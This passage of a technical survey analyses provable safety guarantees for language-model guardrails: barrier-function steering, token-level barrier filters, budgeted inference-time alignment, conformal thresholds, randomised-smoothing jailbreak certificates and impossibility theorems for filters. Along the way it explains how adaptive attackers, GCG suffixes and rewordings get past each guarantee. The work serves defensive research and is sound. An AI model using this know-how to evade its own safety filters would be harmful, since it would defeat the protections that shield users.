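An attack success rate doesn't show whether the controller enforced its constraint. Suppose half of the adaptive attacks on Gemma succeed. If every barrier stayed at zero or above from the first token to the last in nearly all of the successful attacks, the controller did what it was designed to do. Either the boundary was in the wrong place or the later layers produced harmful text from an acceptable state, and raising $\alpha$ wouldn't help. If the barriers were negative in most of the successful attacks even after the correction, the controller failed to enforce its own constraint,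 and an exact projection or a second correction step might solve the problem.

It would be just as useful to count how often the state stays outside the safe set while the model writes a normal refusal. If this happens often, the low success rates don't come from keeping the state inside. Tran and colleagues cite the low success rates as evidence that a single correction is effective, but those rates are measured on the text. Testing the claim about hidden states would require evaluating the barriers once more after each correction, which would add little to the running time. Reporting the lengths of the corrections would also help, since a short correction that prevents a harmful reply is better evidence for the boundary than one that overwrites most of the state.

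All of this evidence comes from small, older models. Llama2-7B dates from 2023 and the others from 2024. Larger models might represent harmful content more clearly, as Uehara and colleagues' work on Qwen3.5-9B suggests, or they might give an attacker more ways to disguise a request. Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer isn't ready for production, and that testing it on leading models would require access to hidden states that companies don't normally share.

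The tests also leave out ordinary features of chatbot use. Each attack in the static tests is a single prompt, so the results don't cover the multi-turn attacks that Hu and colleagues designed their filter to stop. The models also always picked the most likely token, so the tests never included the random jumps that make the next hidden state hard to bound.

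## Which other guarantees can be defended?

A proof about a model's hidden states doesn't guarantee what the model will write. Developers can instead constrain the text itself, because a program can check a possible continuation before the user sees it. They can also accept a weaker guarantee, such as a limit on how often a filter fails or protection against small changes to a prompt.

### A barrier condition on tokens

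Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied the discrete-time barrier condition to text. Their filter sits between the language model and the sampler. It uses a scoring function $h$ that gives any text $x$ a number, which is zero or greater if the text is acceptable. For each candidate token $t$, the filter adds the token to the text, scores the result, and keeps the token only if

$$h(x \oplus t) \ge \gamma\, h(x), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1,$$

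where $x \oplus t$ is the longer text. The filter then sets the probability of every rejected token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far has a score of 0.5 and the model has four candidates for the next token. The last three columns show their probabilities after filtering.

| Token | Original probability | Score of the longer text | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.6$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
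|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | −0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0.1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 0.4 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| D | 10% | 0.6 | 17% | 33% | 100% |

With $\gamma = 0$, the filter is a blocklist that rejects only tokens that make the text unacceptable. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the score must stay at 0.3 or higher, so the filter also rejects B, which would use up most of the margin in one step. With $\gamma = 1$, the filter rejects any token that would lower the score.

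After $k$ tokens the score is at least $\gamma^k h(x_0)$, by the same induction as for other discrete-time barriers. Here, though, a program can check the condition exactly, because the state is the whole text, which determines the probabilities of the next token, and the program can construct the next text for each candidate. The sampler can then pick any token that passes without breaking the constraint. The scorer's output can jump sharply between similar texts, because the filter needs only its values, not its gradient or a Lipschitz constant.

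The first two of the four links from theorem to safe text therefore hold by calculation. The fourth, from a safe hidden state to safe text, is not needed because the constraint is already on the text. Only the third link, whether the scorer's boundary separates safe from unsafe, remains open.

The extended version by Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, also proves that the filter changes the model's probabilities as little as possible. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(Q\|P)$, which is zero if the distributions $Q$ and $P$ are equal and grows as they differ. Let $Z$ be the total original probability of the allowed tokens, and let $P_A$ be the rescaled distribution. For any $Q$ that uses only allowed tokens,

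$$D(Q\|P) = D(Q\|P_A) - \ln Z.$$

The second term doesn't depend on $Q$, and the first is smallest when $Q = P_A$. In the example, the change is 0.51 for $\gamma = 0$, 1.20 for $\gamma = 0.6$ and 2.30 for $\gamma = 1$.

The guarantee still has two conditions. First, the text must start with a score of zero or greater, and a hostile prompt might start it below zero. From a score of −0.5 with $\gamma = 0.8$, the filter accepts a token that leaves the score at −0.4. Second, at least one allowed token must exist at every step. The published algorithm goes down the list of tokens until it has found a set number of allowed ones, but it doesn't specify what to do if the list runs out first. A program could end the reply at that point.

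### What the token filter did in tests

In 2024, Miyaoka and Inoue had Llama 3 8B generate 100 continuations of one sentence opening, each 30 tokens long. A sentiment classifier scored the text, so "acceptable" meant that it sounded positive. The blocklist rejected an average of 210 tokens per continuation, compared with 138 for $\gamma = 0.2$ and 162 for $\gamma = 0.7$. A stricter condition can reduce rejections because it keeps the text away from the boundary, where many possible next tokens would cross it.

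The 2025 version used 50 openings from Reddit. Each had a positive score at the start but led the unfiltered model to write something non-positive. A separate language model rated the results:

| Filter | Tokens rejected per continuation | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| $\gamma = 0$ (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
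| $\gamma = 0.2$ | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| $\gamma = 0.4$ | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| $\gamma = 0.6$ | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| $\gamma = 0.8$ | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

Here the barrier condition has no clear advantage over the blocklist. Two of the intermediate settings rejected fewer tokens and two rejected more, and the ratings hardly differ. Miyaoka and Inoue recommend a $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 over $\gamma = 1$, which they describe as equivalent to the blocklist. But by their formula the blocklist is $\gamma = 0$, so the large improvement over the bottom row isn't an improvement over a blocklist.

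A program can enforce a score exactly and still produce bad text. At the strictest setting, one continuation turned into a string of cheerful hashtags, and its sentiment score kept rising as it stopped making sense. A sentiment score would also be useless for blocking poison recipes, because they can be written in a positive tone.

Another weakness is that the classifier was trained on complete texts, but the filter applies it to unfinished ones. The filter might block "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" at "clumsy". The 2025 version therefore adds a method that draws several tokens at a time and checks the condition only at the end of each block. With blocks of three tokens and two candidate blocks, none of the final texts were non-positive, compared with 30% for a rival method that picks the best candidate but never rejects them all. With five candidates, neither method produced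 any non-positive texts. If the same classifier judged the final texts, the condition guarantees that the filter produces no non-positive ones, so the results provide little evidence of the classifier's accuracy. A later method, *RBCBF*, lets the program go back and rewrite. It treats a violation as the result of risk that built up over the text, and uses that buildup to choose where to restart.

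### A safety budget for the whole reply

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) limits the total harm in a reply. A second neural network, the cost model, assigns each step of the reply a cost of zero or more. The sum of these costs, with later ones discounted, must not exceed a budget $d$.

A limit on the average cost would be too weak, because with a budget of 10, one reply in ten could cost 100 if the other nine cost nothing. Ji and colleagues want the limit to hold "almost surely", meaning that the probability of exceeding it is zero. They therefore add the remaining budget to the state. If the first three sentences cost 3, 4 and 2, the remaining budget is 1, ignoring the discount. Any reply that uses up the budget gets an infinite penalty.

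The theorem concerns the best policy, meaning the token-choosing rule with the lowest expected cost, including penalties. If that cost is finite, the policy keeps replies within the budget almost surely, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of going over budget would make the expected cost infinite.

Ji and colleagues extend this result from text to hidden states, so that a small network can evaluate an unfinished reply. Their state includes the stored information from every earlier token, which a single hidden state does not contain. They assume that this state determines the costs and the next states, and that both meet certain continuity conditions.

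The theorem covers the limit as the penalty for a violation grows, but a computer can't use an infinite penalty. InferenceGuard uses a large number instead, so the best policy may risk a violation to get a better answer. If the penalty is 100 and a risky wording improves the expected quality of the answer by 1, the best policy accepts up to a 1% chance of a violation. InferenceGuard also doesn't compute the best policy. It samples several continuations at a time and uses a trained network to predict which of them will end within the budget.

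InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of replies within a budget of 10 on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% on Beaver-7B, which did. So about 9% of Alpaca's replies exceeded a budget that the theorem's policy would stay within with probability one. A short refusal would probably stay within the budget. If so, a suitable policy exists and the search failed to find it.

A developer could enforce the same limit more simply by computing the cost of every finished reply and showing a fixed refusal whenever the cost exceeds the limit. As long as the refusal itself is within the limit, no user sees a reply that exceeds it. On these prompts, this would replace about 9% of the replies InferenceGuard produces with Alpaca. The method still relies on the cost model to detect harm, and Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

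### Choosing a threshold with a known miss rate

Even when a constraint is enforced exactly, we don't know how often the scorer accepts something harmful. Conformal calibration can put an upper limit on that rate, using unsafe examples that the scorer wasn't trained on.

Suppose a team has $n$ such examples and wants to miss at most a share $\delta$ of unsafe replies. It calculates

$$k = \lfloor \delta (n+1) \rfloor,$$

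where the brackets mean rounding down, and sets the threshold $\tau$ at the $k$-th largest barrier value among the examples. The filter accepts a reply only if its barrier value is above $\tau$. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) gives the rule for danger scores, where high means unsafe, so there the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score.

With 500 examples and a 5% miss rate, $\delta(n+1)$ is 25.05, so $k = 25$. The 25th largest of 500 values is the 476th smallest. If that value is 0.4, the filter must block everything up to 0.4, including replies that the original boundary at zero would have accepted.

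*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) gives a short proof for a similar detector. If the new unsafe reply comes from the same source as the 500 examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 501 places when they are all ranked together. It gets past the filter only if it ranks in the top 25, which has a chance of $25/501$, or 4.99%. With the 475th smallest value as the threshold, the chance would be $26/501$, or 5.19%. Ties can only make the filter stricter.

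The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 501 scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, provided that the team fixed the barrier before looking at the calibration examples. The barrier doesn't have to be smooth or even accurate, but a less accurate barrier must block more harmless replies to meet the 5% limit. One that output random numbers would still meet the limit, but it would block about 95% of harmless replies.

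The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 500, the true miss rate is usually between 3% and 7%, and it is above 5% for nearly half of such sets. A team that wants to be 95% confident that its own filter misses at most 5% can use the 484th smallest value instead. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives this stronger type of guarantee for language models that screen prompts for attacks.

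Very low miss rates need a lot of data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that the method blocks everything if the target miss rate $\delta$ is below about $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of unsafe examples. With 500 unsafe examples, the lowest useful rate is about 0.2%. A rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999.

Those examples shouldn't be tokens from the same few replies, because such tokens are correlated in the same way as BarrierSteer's training labels. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) warns of a similar problem with checks on the actions of AI agents. A robotics paper, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), avoids this correlation by taking one score from each run that ended in a spill. For a chatbot, the team could take the lowest barrier value in each unsafe reply. The filter would then be guaranteed to flag at least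 one token in 95% of new unsafe replies, however strongly the tokens within a reply depend on one another.

This kind of guarantee works better for a filter that blocks replies than for one that steers them. If a controller moves a flagged state until its barrier value is just above $\tau$, the new state no longer comes from the same source as the calibration examples, so the ranking argument doesn't apply to it.

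### When someone chooses prompts to defeat the filter

An attacker can write many versions of a harmful request and use whichever one gets through. The 5% limit still holds for a randomly chosen version, but the attacker chose this one because of its score. An attacker who can compute the barrier may do even better by searching for a prompt whose unsafe reply scores higher than all 500 examples, so that its rank is no longer random.

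*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) says that exchangeability "fails by design" when someone chooses test cases adversarially after seeing the calibration set. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* likewise excludes adaptive attackers from its guarantee. It tests repeated attempts only as a diagnostic.

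The assumption can also fail without an attacker. *ConformalGuard* (2026) calibrated a classifier on legitimate emails from one collection so that it would wrongly flag at most 1% of them. The classifier flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another collection. Some other classifiers stayed below 1% on the new emails.

If the team knows how the new cases differ from the calibration examples, it can give more weight to the examples that resemble the new cases. Nobody knows that difference for an attacker who hasn't struck yet. The team can also keep adjusting the threshold during use. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) does this for machines, comparing the predicted safety value with an updated value after each step. This limits how often, on average over time, the machine takes actions that the learned value function rates as unsafe. A long-run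 average of 1% permits 100 failures in 10,000 conversations, and one attacker could cause all of them in a short time. A chatbot's owners may also never learn which harmful replies they missed, and without that feedback they can't adjust the threshold.

### Certificates for small changes to a prompt

Some guarantees hold against any attacker who changes only a few parts of a prompt. They rely on randomised smoothing, in which a program makes many randomly altered copies of the prompt, runs the model on each, and takes the majority decision.

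SmoothLLM does this by changing characters, and it works well against the strings that GCG adds to harmful requests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that some ways of randomly changing 10% of a string's characters cut the attack's success rate below 1%. But SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that an attack changed this much fails with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, and estimates the decline from tests of actual attacks.

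The vote helps only if most damaged copies are safe. If an attack works on each of nine copies independently with probability 10%, it wins the majority vote only 0.09% of the time. If a fluently worded attack still works on each copy with probability 60%, it wins 73% of the time, so voting makes things worse. Such a certificate therefore depends on how often the attack still works on damaged copies, which the attacker can change.

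Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, seek a certificate that needs no assumption about the attack. Each copy keeps $k$ of the prompt's $N$ tokens, chosen at random, and hides the rest. The model then votes to refuse or comply. If an attacker replaces $r$ tokens, the chance that a copy contains none of them is

$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

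Those copies are identical to copies of the original prompt, so their votes can't change. In the worst case, all the others switch sides. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares for refusing and complying on the original prompt, the majority is certain to survive if

$$p_A - p_B > 2(1-\rho).$$

For a harmful request of 100 tokens, with 10 kept in each copy, the margin is 0.9 if 95% of copies lead to a refusal. With five replaced tokens, $\rho = 0.584$ and the required margin is 0.83, so the refusal is certain to remain. With six, the required margin is 0.96, and the certificate fails. The program estimates the vote shares from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

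The theorem as printed has a different condition, $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\rho$, which is wrong and contradicts the theorem's proof. Suppose each copy keeps 7 of 10 tokens, and the model refuses unless its input contains one particular word. The original prompt doesn't contain the word, so the vote to refuse is unanimous. Replacing one token with that word puts it in 70% of the copies, and the majority switches to complying. The printed condition requires a margin of only 0.4, so it would have wrongly certified the refusal.

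The table compares the median numbers in the paper with the most replacements that the correct condition can cover, even with a unanimous vote. It also gives the model's accuracy on the MMLU exam.

| Share of tokens kept | Most replacements the proof can cover | Median claimed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
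| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

At 70%, the setting Cheng, Yang and colleagues recommend, no certificate is valid even for a single replaced token. The measured results don't depend on the faulty condition. The method cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 84.2% to 1.2% at this setting, so it may still be a good defence against that attack. At the settings where the proof holds, the model receives so little of each prompt that it can't answer many ordinary questions.

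A correct certificate would still cover only prompts close to one that the model is known to refuse. The proof measures closeness by counting the positions at which two prompts differ, so inserting a single word at the beginning can count as changing almost every token after it. "Tell me how to make the poison" and the request for grandmother's special soup may share almost no tokens, though a model that knows the code would answer both with the same recipe. To cover such a rewording, the certificate would have to allow changes to nearly the whole prompt. It would then also cover harmless requests, which the chatbot would have to refuse too.

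### Limits on what filters can do

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that no general method can produce a fast, reliable prompt filter for every language model. In their main theorem, they show that for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful text. The adversarial source runs about as fast as the innocent one, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell their prompts apart.

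The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a long, fixed amount of computation to open. Cryptographers have candidates but no proof that they are secure. The filter's designers may send the model test prompts while they build the filter, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights and design when it is in use. It must also accept innocent prompts with high probability, since otherwise it could reject everything.

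Slower filters can also fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key. In that case, a weaker cryptographic assumption rules out every filter that runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, the usual standard for "efficient".

Ball and colleagues prove that every language model has a counterpart whose harmful replies no efficient reply filter can distinguish from the original model's replies, even if the filter runs longer than the model. An "oracle" that neither the model nor the filter can consult determines which replies are harmful. Its verdict can be thought of as what would happen if somebody acted on the reply. Ball and colleagues note that a reply filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore matters more for a complex business plan with hidden consequences than for a well-known recipe.

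These theorems don't contradict the exact guarantee for a token filter, which is only that a text's score stays at or above zero. The theorem on replies describes cases in which no efficient scorer can detect the harm.

The main theorem doesn't rule out three kinds of defense. The first is a filter with as much computing power as the model, though it would be expensive to run and would itself have to be trustworthy. The second is a service that accepts only a short list of approved prompts, which have too little variety for the theorem to apply. The third is a method that reads hidden states, because it uses the results of the model's own computation instead of trying to match the model's computing power from outside. Probes on hidden states could still fail for other reasons.

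Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorem supports this as a warning about untrusted models in general, but it proves only that some models defeat every fast filter, not that today's chatbots do. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that flaws that look artificial can turn out to be real. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in which attackers used a supposedly theoretical weakness to steal over $60 million. A milder version of the problem already exists in ordinary chatbots, when a model can unscramble a recipe that a small filter cannot read.

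### The guarantees side by side

The table includes the two main types of hidden-state guarantee for comparison.

| Guarantee | Object | Assumptions | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projection, as in LiSeCo | The hidden state at each steered layer | A flat boundary and corrections of any size | The boundary may be wrong, and later layers may still produce harmful text |
| Barrier steering, as in BarrierSteer | The modelled motion of a hidden state | A smooth barrier, a good local model of the motion, and enough control authority | Sampled tokens make the real state jump, and the boundary may be wrong |
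| Barrier filter on tokens | The score of the text after each token or block | An acceptable starting text and an allowed next step | The scorer may accept harmful text |
| Almost-sure safety | The total cost of a reply | A best policy with finite expected cost | The program only approximates that policy, and the cost model may miss harm |
| Conformal threshold | The average share of unsafe replies that the filter misses | New unsafe replies exchangeable with the calibration examples | Attackers choose prompts that break this assumption |
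| Smoothing over hidden tokens | The decision to refuse a given prompt after a few token replacements | A large majority for refusal, and copies that keep few tokens | Rewording changes too many tokens, and the model loses much of its ability |
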